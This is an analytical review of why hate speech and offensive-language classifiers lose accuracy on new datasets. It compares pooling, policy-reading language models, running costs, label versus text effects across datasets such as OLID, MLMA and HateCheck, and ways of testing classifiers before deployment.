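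Their results on pooling count against the view that broader data is always better. Training one model on all 14 languages helped seven and hurt seven, and the average fell by about 3 points. English, French, Spanish and German gained 2 to 5 points, while Persian and Malay each lost 16. The difference in dataset sizes does not fully explain Persian's loss, because it still lost 13 points when each language contributed the same 2,000 posts. That limit removed only 60 of Persian's 2,060 training posts, so the loss must have come from adding posts in other languages.

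Pooling only languages that had transferred well to one another worked better. No language did worse, and the average gain was about 3 points. Bokaei and colleagues chose these groups from the transfer scores, so they could expect some improvement, but the pattern also held for two versions of Google's Gemma model. Broader data seems to help when the added material resembles what the classifier will face, but someone preparing for truly new material can't always arrange that.

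### Giving the model a written policy

A written policy can give a classifier the rule a new platform follows, which neither pooling datasets nor using a larger model can do. *Alignment Inertia* (2026), a study of whether such instructions override what a model learned in training, uses two very different policies. The permissive one removes a post only if it "explicitly dehumanizes people based on protected characteristics", while the strict one removes anything that might seem disrespectful to any person or group. Only the strict policy would remove "That presenter is an idiot". A conventional classifier would need two sets of labels and two rounds of training to follow both policies.

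Several companies have trained models specifically to read policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi. Its training data deliberately includes contradictory examples, in which the right label depends on the policy, so the model can't succeed by memorising what is usually forbidden. The paper reports that the model matches or exceeds the accuracy of much larger general models in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment.

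OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 20b, in October 2025. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which a model applies several policies to a text at once and gets credit only if every answer is right. The larger model got 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for the model it was built from. These scores understate how often the models are right on a single policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. The improvement over the original model suggests that training to read policies works, at least on OpenAI's internal test.

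The most informative independent test is less encouraging about specialised models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave models the social network Bluesky's policy, about 3,000 words, and asked them to apply it to posts from the site, including any images. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. In another 1,000 posts, which Bluesky hadn't flagged but which closely resembled ones it had, 35% did.

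| Model | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, posts resembling flagged ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 (built from Llama 4) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
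| Shieldstral (built from Mistral) | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | – |

Without any labelled examples from Bluesky, Gemini 3.5 found more than five times as many of the harmful posts as the site's own system. About 45% of its flags were wrong, mostly because harmful posts are rare. By the odds formula, its false positive rate was about 1.5% on random posts and about 11% on posts resembling flagged ones, even though its F1 was much higher on the latter.

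The safety models Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral both did worse than the general models they came from. Llama Guard's result is understandable because it learned a fixed list of harms. But Shieldstral, like gpt-oss-safeguard, was trained to follow whatever policy it receives, and it still flagged 34% of the random posts. So a model that is good at following policies in general, according to its makers, can still apply a particular one far too strictly.

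A policy with detailed rules, compared with a bare list of labels, raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the number of flags. Few answers changed, but the random sample contained so few harmful posts that even a small number of changes made a large difference.

These figures are limited evidence about offensive language. The random sample contains only about 27 harmful posts, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Bluesky's policy also covers pornography and graphic images, which are a different problem from insults.

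Results for the newest models are scarce. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (November 2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon on HateXplain with a written three-way policy (hate speech, offensive, normal) and a "playbook" of detailed interpretations learned from a few hundred labelled posts. Its macro-F1 of 0.68 was well above the 0.60 that HIPPO reached without HateXplain's training data, but no better than the 0.70 that Edman and colleagues list as the best published result, from a BERT model. One likely reason is that HateXplain's annotators disagreed about nearly half of the posts, and a model cannot work out from a policy which way a particular split vote went.

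Past moderation decisions can supply details that a policy leaves out. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions like a language model but return only a choice or a probability. On tests that included Facebook's hate speech policy and the rules of individual Reddit communities, Jev generally chose the right rule more often when it also saw the five most similar posts that people had already judged. With Laya, the examples often changed only how many posts it flagged. For OLID and HateXplain, the examples came from the dataset being tested, so those results apply to a platform that already has some labelled posts.

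On Bluesky, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the detailed policy and 0.59 with examples of past decisions instead, but the examples cost nearly three times as much to process.

### Running costs

Small costs per post add up because a platform has to check every post. Applying Bluesky's full policy to the 4,000 test posts with Gemini 3.5 cost about $49, or 1.2 cents each. At that rate, checking the 375 million public tweets posted on the day HateDay studied would cost about $4.6 million a day, or $1.7 billion a year. Gemma 4, which anyone can run on their own hardware, processed 49 posts with text and images a minute in the researchers' set-up, so keeping up with the same traffic would take more than 5,000 copies running around the clock. Checking text alone is cheaper, and prices may fall, but a BERT-sized classifier costs a tiny fraction of this.

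Speed is a separate constraint. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a model must answer within 100 milliseconds to filter posts before they appear. For CoPE, they report only that it responds in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a good, explained decision matters more than speed, or when developers have too few labelled posts to train a classifier. According to TechInformed, the company also cautions that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

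A small classifier could cut the cost by scoring every post and sending only the top 1% to the large model, which would reduce the daily bill in the example above to about $46,000. But the large model would never process the posts that the small one scored too low, and in the Nigerian data the top 1% contained only 60% of the hateful tweets. The small classifier's weakness on new material would limit the whole system.

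Large models can also label training posts for small ones. In the April 2026 study, four language models labelled about 240,000 web texts, and the researchers added these to the human-labelled data for the smallest Llama. Its score on the nine unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.48 to 0.60. The larger Qwen gained almost nothing from the same labels but still scored much higher, at 0.76. A small model can therefore acquire some of a large one's ability to handle new material, and a platform could afford to run the small model on every post.

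## Does the drop come from the text or from the labels?

A classifier can do worse on a new dataset because the posts are unfamiliar, or because the new annotators would label even familiar posts differently. Better models and broader training data should help with unfamiliar posts. But if datasets label the same kind of post differently, no single classifier can match all of them, because it gives each post only one label. One would have to tell the classifier which labeling rule to apply, as is possible with a language model.

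The drop comes from both the text and the labels, and *xList-Hate* names both causes. A change in text alone can cause a large drop, since Yoder and colleagues' classifiers failed on new target groups even when every collection had the same prevalence and the same mix of labelling rules. It remains unclear how much each cause contributes in an ordinary cross-dataset test, where text and labels change together.

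### The same tweets under two rules

AbusEval relabels the tweets in OLID, so a classifier can be tested on the same text with different labels. AbusEval counts a tweet as abusive only if it insults or offends a person or group, which leaves out swearing aimed at nobody. Of the 860 test tweets, 240 are offensive by OLID's labels and 178 are abusive by AbusEval's. If all the abusive tweets are also offensive, the two sets of labels disagree on 62 tweets, and a classifier that matches either set perfectly scores a macro-F1 of 0.90 on the other, a drop of about 10 points that comes from the labels alone.

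In *HateBERT* (2021), Caselli, Basile and colleagues trained BERT on each version and on HatEval, then tested each model on all three. The table shows macro-F1.

| Trained on | Tested on OLID | Tested on AbusEval | Tested on HatEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLID | 0.803 | 0.726 | 0.545 |
| AbusEval | 0.710 | 0.727 | 0.611 |
| HatEval | 0.572 | 0.590 | 0.480 |

On AbusEval, the model trained with OLID's labels did as well as the model trained with AbusEval's own. On OLID, the model trained with AbusEval's labels scored 9 points lower than the model trained with OLID's. The model trained on HatEval, which has different tweets as well as different labels, scored 23 points lower on OLID than OLID's own model.

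The extra 14 points may not come from the text alone, because HatEval's labelling rule is also further from OLID's than AbusEval's is. An insult to a politician, for example, is offensive under OLID's rule but harmless under HatEval's. HatEval is also an awkward comparison because, on its test set, both of the other models beat the one trained on HatEval, so its training and test tweets apparently don't match well.

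### Wikipedia comments and tweets

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tried to separate the two causes, which they call "task formulation bias" (a difference in definitions and annotation) and "selection bias" (a difference in topics or in the share of abusive posts). They trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets from two datasets, one by Founta and colleagues and the other by Waseem and Hovy.

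Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to divide the comments into 20 topics. Eleven were about running Wikipedia, such as editing, deleting and citing. These topics accounted for 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then removed the normal comments on these topics and trained the classifier again.

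| Test tweets | Correct label, all training comments | Correct label, after the removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive (Founta and colleagues) | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta and colleagues) | 62% | 67% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% |
| Normal (Founta and colleagues) | 96% | 97% |

Scores improved in every row, and the score on Wikipedia itself stayed at 0.89. Removing normal comments also raises the toxic share of the training data, which could by itself make a classifier flag more comments. But when the researchers removed normal comments at random, the classifier caught more abuse and also wrongly flagged more normal tweets. Removing them by topic made it catch more abuse and wrongly flag fewer normal tweets, so the topics probably mattered. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, half of them toxic, barely changed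 the results.

Removing topics gains 1 to 5 points, while the gap between abusive and sexist tweets is 68 points. Broad differences in topic explain almost none of that gap. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko report the classifier's accuracy for three groups of topics (general, related to offence or identity, and specific to Wikipedia). By their figures, the classifier would catch about 27% of the sexist tweets instead of 26% if those tweets were spread across the groups in the same way as the abusive ones.

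The obvious remaining explanation is the difference in definitions, which Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko point to. Wikipedia's annotators looked for rude or disrespectful comments, which is close to Founta and colleagues' "abusive" but quite different from Waseem and Hovy's "sexist". But they also note that the Wikipedia comments contain few examples of hate against particular groups, so a classifier trained on them could miss sexism under any definition. The classifier caught every sexist tweet that the topic model placed in its swearing topic, so the ones it missed were all in other topics. Testing the two explanations would require people to label the missed tweets using Wikipedia's rule. If they labelled the tweets toxic, the classifier failed on the text; otherwise, it was right by the rule it learned.

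### Subtracting one score from another

Ren and colleagues put numbers on the causes in a different way. Their multilingual BERT, trained on OLID, had a macro-F1 of 0.795 on OLID's test set. On MLMA it scored 0.431 in English, 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic. The English posts are in the same language as the training data, so they count the whole English loss as a dataset effect and any further loss as a language effect:

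dataset effect = 0.795 − 0.431 = 0.364

language effect, French = 0.431 − 0.366 = 0.065

language effect, Arabic = 0.431 − 0.254 = 0.177

They conclude that most of the loss comes from differences in annotation standards between OLID and MLMA, not from language. The subtraction can't show that annotation standards are responsible, because the 0.364 also includes the effects of changes in topic and prevalence and of their own label mapping.

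The share of offensive posts alone makes a large difference here. After the mapping, 88.2% of the English MLMA posts count as offensive. A program that labels every post offensive therefore has a precision of 0.882 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.937 for offensive posts. Its F1 for harmless posts is 0 because it never labels a post harmless. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.469, higher than the trained model's 0.431. The same program scores 0.443 in French and 0.421 in Arabic, also above the model's scores in those languages.

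We can estimate how much of the loss comes from prevalence by calculating what the model would score on MLMA with the same error rates as on OLID. It caught 67.9% of OLID's offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. The table applies those two rates to each part of MLMA.

| | English | French | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of posts counted as offensive | 88.2% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
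| Expected macro-F1 at OLID's error rates | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Actual macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Loss that prevalence doesn't explain | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

So prevalence could account for about half of the English "dataset effect". The other half is a real loss. If the model still wrongly flagged 10% of harmless posts, a score of 0.431 would mean it caught only about 41% of the offensive ones.

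The language effect, however, comes out larger than Ren and colleagues report. The French and Arabic posts are more evenly split between abusive and harmless than the English ones, which should have raised the model's scores in those languages and hidden part of the loss. Subtracting the English loss of 0.18 from the other two leaves about 0.14 for French, roughly double the published figure, and 0.29 for Arabic, roughly one and a half times the published figure. For Arabic, the language effect is now larger than the remaining dataset effect. The model's Arabic score is also close to the 0.21 that a program would get by never flagging anything, which suggests that it labelled nearly every Arabic post harmless. This looks more like a failure to recognise Arabic abuse than a different standard for what counts as abuse.

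These are rough estimates, and the remaining English loss of 0.18 still has more than one cause. Some of it must come from noisy labels, because MLMA's annotators agreed very little. Toraman and colleagues cite a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.153, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The label mapping can also raise or lower scores. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* warns that merging hate, offence and abuse into one class may inflate recall on datasets whose original class was broader.

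Subject matter can also contribute to the language effect, since the posts in each language may concern different subjects. Bokaei and colleagues found that Arabic and Urdu training posts helped a model detect religious and political hate in Persian more than English or French posts did, although the English and French posts also contain such hate. They think Arabic helps because its posts resemble Persian political discussion. *XHATE-999* (Glavaš, Karan and Vulić, 2020) offers a better control because its test set has the same posts in six languages, so the subject stays the same when the language changes.

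### What it costs to repair the loss

Ren and colleagues also tested two ways of adapting the model to MLMA. They either continued training it on 500 MLMA posts in a single language or trained it jointly on OLID and half of MLMA (about 6,500 posts). They tested three versions of the joint training. The last row of the table shows the program that labels every post "offensive".

| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
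| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| OLID, then 500 posts in the test language | 0.435, 0.530 or 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| OLID and MLMA merged | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Merged, with languages balanced | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| OLID, then MLMA with some OLID mixed in | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
| None (always "offensive") | 0.218 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.421 |

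Training on 500 posts worked about as well on MLMA as joint training did, but it lowered the model's OLID score by 36 points when the posts were English, 27 when they were French and 14 when they were Arabic. Joint training lowered it by only 3 to 4 points, so the advice to keep some of the original data in the training set is sound.

Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to forgetting, since the model saw no OLID tweets during the extra training. A more specific explanation is that the model may have learned to call nearly everything offensive, because about 441 of the 500 English posts would have been offensive. The three English runs scored 0.686, 0.371 and 0.248 on OLID, and the lowest score is close to the 0.218 that a model would get by always answering "offensive". The damage also shrank as the offensive share of the new posts fell.

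The same correction applies to the gains on MLMA. Adaptation raised the Arabic score by 43 points, but always answering "offensive" would have raised it by 17. In English, the best version of the model scores only 7 points higher than always answering "offensive".

Ren and colleagues reason that if training on OLID still helps when only a few new posts are available, the gap must come mainly from annotation standards rather than a weak model. OLID training did help, but a model can also learn new vocabulary or adjust to a new proportion of offensive posts from 500 examples, so quick recovery doesn't show that the labels were the problem.

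They also conclude that the balance of classes in the new data matters more for transfer than the distance between languages. This is hard to establish with three languages, because English, French and Arabic rank in the same order on both measures. Arabic has the most balanced classes and is also the furthest from English.

### Changing the definition in the prompt

Researchers can give a language model the same posts and change only the written definition of hate speech. Dragomir (2026) did this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, using 3,728 short test sentences from an extended version of HateCheck. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled every sentence under seven definitions. Three were general definitions of increasing strictness, and the others came from Meta's policy, Reddit's policy,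 Croatian criminal law and a theoretical framework.

| | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy across the seven definitions | 84–86% | 81–89% |
| Sentences wrong under all seven | 355 (9.5%) | 228 (6.1%) |
| Of these, sentences that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it | 195 | 135 |

The errors that persisted under every definition are the best evidence here that some failures come from the text. "Calling women cockroaches is such a horrible thing to do" isn't hate speech by any of the seven definitions, yet the models often flagged sentences like it. Calculations from the published counts show that these persistent errors made up 59–69% of Llama's mistakes under any one definition and 32–54% of Qwen's.

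The remaining errors are harder to classify, because Dragomir scored all seven definitions against the same HateCheck labels. Under the Croatian legal definition, which requires public incitement to violence or hatred, Qwen missed 469 of the 2,563 hateful sentences, compared with 89 under Reddit's. Some of those 469 answers may be correct under the Croatian definition. HateCheck labels "My dog is smarter than any woman could ever be" as hateful, but the sentence is hard to see as incitement, so a model that followed the law exactly would be marked wrong.

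Qwen may not have been applying the legal definition, though. Under the same definition, Llama flagged more sentences, including 47% of the harmless ones, its highest rate of false positives under any definition. The definition made one model stricter and the other more lenient, so a model given a new definition in the prompt does not necessarily apply it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones classify at least 95% of HateCheck's sentences correctly, so many of the persistent errors have probably disappeared.

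### Relabelling several datasets under one rule

To settle the question, researchers could take several thousand posts from each of several datasets, remove duplicates, shuffle the posts and hide where each came from. The same trained annotators would label all of them under one detailed guideline. The researchers would then pick posts so that every dataset had the same share of offensive ones, and run the usual cross-dataset test twice, once with the original labels and once with the new ones.

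When the datasets are relabeled under one guideline, only the text differs between them, so any remaining drop comes from the text. If classifiers lost 25 points with the original labels and 15 with the new ones, the difference in labels would account for 10 of the 25 points. Repeating the test with a second guideline would be worthwhile, because the text might matter less under a broad rule that covers swearing than under a narrow rule about hate speech.

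No study seems to have fully separated the effect of the text from that of the labels. The closest attempt with human annotators is *Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023). Korre and colleagues took 1,000 posts in equal numbers from four sets: Davidson and colleagues' hate speech, the same team's offensive tweets, Kumar and colleagues' Facebook posts and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Half of the posts in each set were harmful by the original labels. Crowd workers relabelled the posts under definitions of toxic, abusive, offensive and hateful language, and under a definition combining all four. Korre and colleagues then trained a BERT model on other posts from each set, with the original labels, and tested it against both the old and the new labels.

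Relabelling the same test posts changed accuracy by anything from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 21. The model trained on Davidson and colleagues' hate speech data correctly classified 82% of the posts from that dataset by the original labels, but only 64% by the new hate speech labels. The new annotators used Davidson and colleagues' own definition, so the 18-point drop comes from who applied the definition and how, not from its wording.

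The new labels also removed the advantage of testing on familiar text. By the original labels, the four models averaged about 77% on their own datasets and 71% on the others. By the combined definition, they averaged about 71% on their own and 74% on the others. This suggests that much of the advantage came from testing with the same kind of labels the models were trained on, but I would put little weight on the exact figures. Each comes from at most 250 posts per dataset, and the annotators agreed poorly, so the new labels are very noisy. A full experiment would also train the models on the new labels, which this one didn't do. Better annotation schemes may not reduce the noise. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) relabelled three datasets of toxic text with several labels per post and found that this didn't reliably improve agreement.

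A language model can relabel far more posts than people can, but its strengths and biases affect all the labels. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to relabel posts in four datasets and trained a BERT model on each. Half the posts in every test set were harmful, so differences in prevalence couldn't affect the comparison. For each test set, the table shows the average F1 score of the three models trained on the other datasets.

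| Test dataset | Original labels | Training posts relabelled | Training and test posts relabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Founta and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HateXplain | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

If inconsistent labels caused most of the drop, using GPT-4o as the single annotator for all four datasets should have raised the scores a good deal, but the average didn't change. However, GPT-4o relabelled only the posts that seemed to have caused mistakes on a small trusted set, so most of the original labels stayed the same. It checked about half of Waseem and Hovy's training tweets, 28% of Founta and colleagues', 12% of HateXplain's posts and 6% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The scores rose on the two datasets where it checked the most and fell on the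 two where it checked the least. That pattern would fit a larger role for labels, but four datasets are too few to be sure. Almohaimeed and colleagues also don't report how each model did on its own dataset, so these changes can't be compared with the size of the drop.

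## Which tests predict performance on new material?

Anyone choosing a classifier for a new site needs to know beforehand how well it will work there. A score on ordinary held-out posts is a poor guide, and researchers disagree about what to use instead. Some split existing datasets so that the test posts differ more from the training posts, which is cheap because the labels already exist. Others write short test cases that each check for a known weakness. Still others trust only a random sample of posts from the new site, labelled under its rules, which is the most direct test and the most expensive.

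### Holding out whole groups of posts

Splitting a dataset by author lowered the early systems' scores sharply, but many datasets don't record who wrote each post. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, split datasets using only the posts and their labels. They fine-tuned a model such as BERT on a dataset and recorded the list of numbers it computed for each post just before assigning a label. The model processes posts with similar lists in similar ways, so they used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the posts by these lists into 3 to 50 groups.

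In the harsher of their two methods, they took the group farthest from the others and added its nearest neighbours until they had a tenth of the posts for testing. They trained a new model on the remaining posts. Both sets had the same proportion of each label, so a difference in prevalence couldn't affect the result.

On a Reddit dataset, the F1 for hate fell from about 0.82 to between 0 and 0.25 in most runs. The table shows macro-F1 on HateXplain from Züfle (2023), the master's thesis behind *Latent Feature-Based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*. The last column gives scores on posts set aside at random before the grouping.

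| Model | Random split | Held-out groups | Posts set aside at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| BERT-medium | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The models had learned the task as well as usual and failed only on the held-out groups, where they scored below the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing.

The scores may be this low because the method picks out posts with doubtful labels, which are common in HateXplain. The first model had trained on the labels of the posts it was grouping, so its numbers for each post partly reflect how well the post fitted its label. In one of the RoBERTa splits, the held-out posts lay between the normal and hateful regions. When Züfle grouped the Reddit posts using models that hadn't seen the labels, accuracy fell by at most 7 points.

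Word cues probably contributed to the drop too. It tended to be larger when more categories of hate keyword were scarce in the training set, with a correlation of 0.47 on Reddit and 0.32 on HateXplain.

Züfle and colleagues say their splits probably underestimate real-world performance and advise against treating the splits as typical. The splits also don't help much in choosing a model, because every model scores near or below chance on them.

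### Training on earlier posts and testing on later ones

A split by date is closer to real use, since platforms apply classifiers to posts written after the training data. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-style models on the earliest 70% of each of five datasets and tested them on the latest 15%, keeping the share of abusive posts equal. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

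| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Split by date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Italian tweets about immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Founta and colleagues | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chinese posts about sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 |

*HALTT* (2026) calls sharp drops in performance over time a consistent finding, and *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) found that an Italian BERT model was highly sensitive to the time between its training and test tweets. But the Chinese dataset, which covers the longest period, shows almost no drop.

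How researchers collected the posts seems to matter more than the length of the period. One of Waseem and Hovy's search terms was the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, and most of the abusive tweets in the latest part of their dataset are about its contestants, whom the training part hardly mentions. The Chinese dataset, by contrast, came from searches for general terms such as "feminism".

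A language model that Jin and colleagues used without training it on the dataset scored 7 points higher on the later English tweets than on a random selection, so the later tweets weren't harder in themselves. Splitting the tweets by date may also have separated some of the dataset's few prolific authors, since the researchers didn't control for authorship.

In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested in the opposite direction, from recent posts to old ones. A Llama 3 model trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 0.91 on tweets from 2021 and 0.88 on those from 2022, but only 0.58 and 0.57 on those from 2013 and 2014. Distance in time explains only part of this fall of about 32 points, because a model trained on tweets from all ten years still scored 23 points lower on the two early years than on the two recent ones. GPT-5, with no training on the dataset,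 also scored only 0.60 and 0.56 on the early years. Scores for those years may be low partly because hateful tweets were rarer then.

A classifier's F1 can fall on newer posts because fewer of them are hateful, even if the classifier has barely become worse at telling hateful posts from others. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and most other models declined too. The researchers suggest that models rely on old word associations. But the share of hateful posts in the sample also fell, from about half to about 30%, judging by the scores of a model that never flagged anything. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, and that its false positive rate rose only from 31% to 36%. The change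 in prevalence alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for 0.13 of the 0.16 drop.

A split by date also can't detect a change in what people find offensive if the same team labelled all the posts at the end of the period.

### Hand-built test cases

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created HateCheck, the best-known set of hand-built cases. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From this they listed 59 abilities that a detector should have and kept 29, which they call functions. They dropped any for which people disagree about what counts as hateful, such as humour.

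Eighteen functions cover kinds of hate, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with each of seven groups. Five annotators checked every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that case and all others from the same template. That left 3,728 cases.

The first systems tested were two BERT models, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets and the other on Founta and colleagues', and two commercial classifiers, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases that each classified correctly.

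| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful: "We should get rid of [group]" | 91 | 84 | 100 | 2 |
| Harmless: "No [group] deserves to die" | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Harmless: quotes hate to condemn it | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Harmless: "I live with two [group]" | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| All hateful cases | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |
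| All harmless cases | 36 | 49 | 48 | 87 |

Perspective caught every threat in the first row but also flagged nearly every sentence in the second, which uses much the same words with the opposite meaning. The BERT models' macro-F1 scores on their own datasets, 0.71 and 0.70, did not reveal this kind of error. SiftNinja flagged hardly anything, so its 96% on negated hate is not evidence that it could recognize negation. Results on harmless cases are informative only alongside results on similar hateful ones.

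A high score on HateCheck has not meant a high score on real traffic, partly because hate is much rarer in real traffic. HateCheck's test cases are also unusually clear. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators had disagreed more often on the hateful tweets that detectors missed.

HateCheck and HateDay also define hate differently. HateCheck doesn't treat political groups as protected, and its non-hateful cases include "Death to all capitalists". HateDay's annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hateful. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in HateDay's German sample, so a classifier that followed HateCheck's rule perfectly would miss most of the hate in that sample.

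The conclusions drawn from HateCheck can depend on how its cases are labelled. Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, relabelled an extended version of HateCheck with a separate "offensive" category and corrected some errors. A model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets often labelled the hateful cases "clean", whereas on the tweets themselves it mostly confused hateful with offensive.

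Some functions don't carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalent.

### Labelling posts from the site itself

If 0.7% of posts are hateful, finding 100 hateful ones requires labelling about 14,300 random posts (100/0.007). With three annotators for each post, as in HateDay, that is about 43,000 judgements. At 15 seconds per judgement, an assumed figure, and the £16 an hour that Röttger and colleagues paid, the work takes about 180 hours and costs about £2,900.

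A large platform can easily afford to label a test set once, but it has to pay again for each language and labelling rule, and whenever the posts change. The cost also rises as hate gets rarer. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 tweets per country and found 430 hateful ones in India but only 31 in Kenya, where finding 100 would mean labelling about 64,500 tweets. Even with 100 hateful tweets, a classifier that catches 80 of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 71% to 87%.

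Researchers can find hateful posts faster by labelling more of the posts a classifier scores highly. They then weight each labelled post by the number of posts it represents, so the results still describe the whole site.

Suppose a site has a million posts, 7,000 of them hateful. The top-scoring 100,000 posts contain 5,600 of the hateful ones, or 80%. (In HateDay, the top tenth contained 70–90% of the hate for most languages and countries.) Researchers label 2,000 posts from the top tenth, each representing 50 posts, and 1,000 from the rest, each representing 900. They can expect to find about 112 hateful posts in the first sample and one or two in the second. On average, that is more than they would find by labeling 14,300 random posts.

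This saves a lot of labelling when measuring precision, because researchers would have to label about 20,000 randomly sampled posts to get 2,000 from the top tenth. But the sample measures recall poorly, because recall depends on the hateful posts outside the top tenth, and the sample contains hardly any of those. The table shows what the researchers would conclude if they flagged the whole top tenth, which has a true recall of 80%.

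| Hateful posts found among the 1,000 lower-scoring ones | Estimated recall | Chance of this result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 86% | 33% |
| 2 | 76% | 26% |
| 3 | 67% | 13% |
| 4 or more | 61% or less | 7% |

About one time in five, the classifier would appear to miss no hateful posts. Labelling more of the lower-scoring posts fixes this but removes the saving in labels. Even with the best division of labels between higher- and lower-scoring posts, measuring recall as accurately as a random sample does would take about 97% as many labels. Dividing the posts into more than two score bands could save more, provided the scores still separate hateful posts from harmless ones among the lower-scoring posts.

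The risk is greatest when the classifier used for sampling is weak. For Turkish, the top tenth contained only 40% of the hate, so most of it would be in the thinly sampled part. The sample can also be a poor test of a second classifier that catches hate the first one misses, because the second classifier's advantage would depend on a few heavily weighted posts.

Unless test results are weighted to correct for how the posts were sampled, they describe the sample rather than the site. Bokaei and colleagues chose half of each year's tweets at random and the other half evenly across ten bands of a classifier's scores. About 31% of the combined dataset is hateful, so precision measured on it would not hold for ordinary Persian tweets.

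### What a pass or a failure shows

The tests differ in which problems they can detect.

| Problem | Splits by feature group or date | HateCheck | Random sample from the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading word cues | Yes, if the cue no longer works in the test posts | Yes, for the cues it covers | Yes, but with few examples of each |
| A different labelling rule | No, because one rule covers all the posts | Only where the classifier departs from HateCheck's rule | Yes, if annotators apply the site's rule |
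| A different prevalence | No, because the label shares are kept equal | No | Yes |

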